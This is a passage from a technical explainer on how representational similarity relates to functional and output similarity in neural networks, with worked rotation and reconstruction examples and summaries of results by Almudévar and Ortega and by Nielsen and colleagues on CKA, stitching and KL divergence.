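*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity. This is consistent with the results above, despite seeming to contradict them, because of how the paper defines both terms.

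Usable information measures how much a representation Z helps to predict a target Y when only certain predictors are allowed. If V is the set of allowed predictors, then

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

where H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach from Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without Z. If V contains only linear predictors, information that is present in Z but not linearly readable doesn't count.

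Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither offers usable information about the task that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if an allowed map can rebuild each from the other without loss. The theorem that representational similarity implies functional similarity follows almost directly. If a map turns Z₁ into exactly Z₂, any predictor that works on Z₂ also works on Z₁ after the map is applied, provided that the map and predictor together count as an allowed predictor.

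A frozen network has only one readout, and nobody inserts a map in front of it. Suppose it chooses class A when the first coordinate of its activation is positive and class B otherwise. Now rotate every activation by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a):

| Original activation | Original choice | Rotated activation | Frozen readout | Refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | (−1, 1) | B | A |
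| (1, −1) | A | (1, 1) | A | A |
| (−1, 1) | B | (−1, −1) | B | B |
| (−1, −1) | B | (1, −1) | A | B |

CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. A refitted readout uses the second coordinate and makes every choice correctly, so the rotation hasn't removed any linearly usable information. The frozen readout still uses the first coordinate and gets half of the choices wrong. A rotation of 180 degrees would make it get all of them wrong and still leave CKA at 1.

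Squared error does detect the rotation, giving a relative error of 141 per cent. It is therefore the more appropriate measure for an SAE reconstruction inserted into its own network, despite its other faults. The theorem also holds in this setting, because if the only allowed map is the identity, two representations are similar only when they are identical, and identical activations give identical outputs.

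Even a small reconstruction loss can remove the information that determines the class. Almudévar and Ortega measure how well each of two representations can be rebuilt from the other, using the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by the best allowed map, and take the lower value as the score. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is ±10 and its second is ±0.1, with independent signs, and the class depends on the second. A representation that keeps only the first coordinate scores 0.9999, but no readout, even a refitted one, can recover the class from it.

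Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers to test how the two kinds of similarity are related in practice. As the reconstruction score approached 1, the share of pairs whose stitched accuracy was above 95 per cent of the original approached 100 per cent. Losses like the one in this example therefore seem to have been rare in these networks, though the study did not include transformers or language models.

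Many pairs with low reconstruction scores had high stitched accuracy. Two classifiers can discard different irrelevant details, such as the background of a photograph, and keep the same information about the class. But the unrestricted maps in this test were fitted to the task, so unusual activations like those Balogh and Jelasity found may have raised some of these accuracies.

Stitching in one direction can't show that two representations hold the same information. A network's early layer can always replace a later one, because the layers between them map one to the other, but the later layer may have lost details that the early one has. Almudévar and Ortega found that stitched accuracy often differed considerably between the two directions.

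### Similar outputs from dissimilar representations

If two networks give exactly the same probabilities, their last activations must be closely related. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models in which the probability of output y is proportional to

exp(f(x) · u(y))

where f(x) is the final activation and u(y) is the output vector for y. Most language models and classifiers have this form. If two such models agree exactly on every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. The result requires the activations and output vectors to vary in every direction of the space, which is easy to satisfy in a language model with many more tokens than coordinates.

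Almost equal output probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear map relates their activations.

The construction works by changing which classes are neighbours. Suppose six output vectors of length ρ point in equally spaced directions around a circle, and each image's activation has length 1 and points towards its class. In the first model, the neighbours of "cat" are "dog" and "frog". In the second, they are "ship" and "truck", and "dog" and "frog" are one place further away. For a picture of a cat, the logit of "cat" exceeds those of its neighbours by ρ/2. At ρ = 18, the first model gives "dog" and "frog" a probability of about 0.0001 each, and the second gives them probabilities close to zero. The KL divergence between the two models' outputs is only about 0.004 nats,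 and it shrinks as ρ grows, even though the activations stay the same.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models like these. Raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the activations never exceeded 0.001. (An exact linear relationship would give 1.) KL divergence weights each class by its probability, so a confident model's output shows which class is most probable but very little about how the others are arranged.

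Models with close outputs do have similar representations if closeness is measured by a stricter distance, which compares log-probabilities and counts unlikely outputs as much as likely ones. For each output, Nielsen and colleagues rescale its log-probability in both models and measure how much the difference between the models varies across inputs. They do the same across outputs for each input, and the distance is essentially the largest of these variations. If the distance is at most ε, and the models meet certain conditions on how their activations and outputs vary, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates.

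In practice, the dissimilarity measure never exceeds 1 by much, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for two coordinates and about 0.0001 for 4,096. The bound also requires the comparison to include all outputs but one, which for a language model is nearly the whole vocabulary.

It is less clear how often trained networks behave like the construction. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations and found two that arranged the classes differently. Trucks were between cars and ships in one model, and between cars and horses in the other. The models' test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the average canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions differed considerably. The pair shows that models with nearly equal test losses can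 have different representations, but it doesn't show this for models with nearly the same outputs.

Larger networks may agree more. On a simple artificial task, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar representations and, by the stricter distance, closer output distributions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* reports that CKA between separately trained image classifiers approaches 1 as they get wider. Nielsen and colleagues' theorems cover only the final activation. Nobody has yet established in general how far even identical outputs determine the representations in earlier layers.
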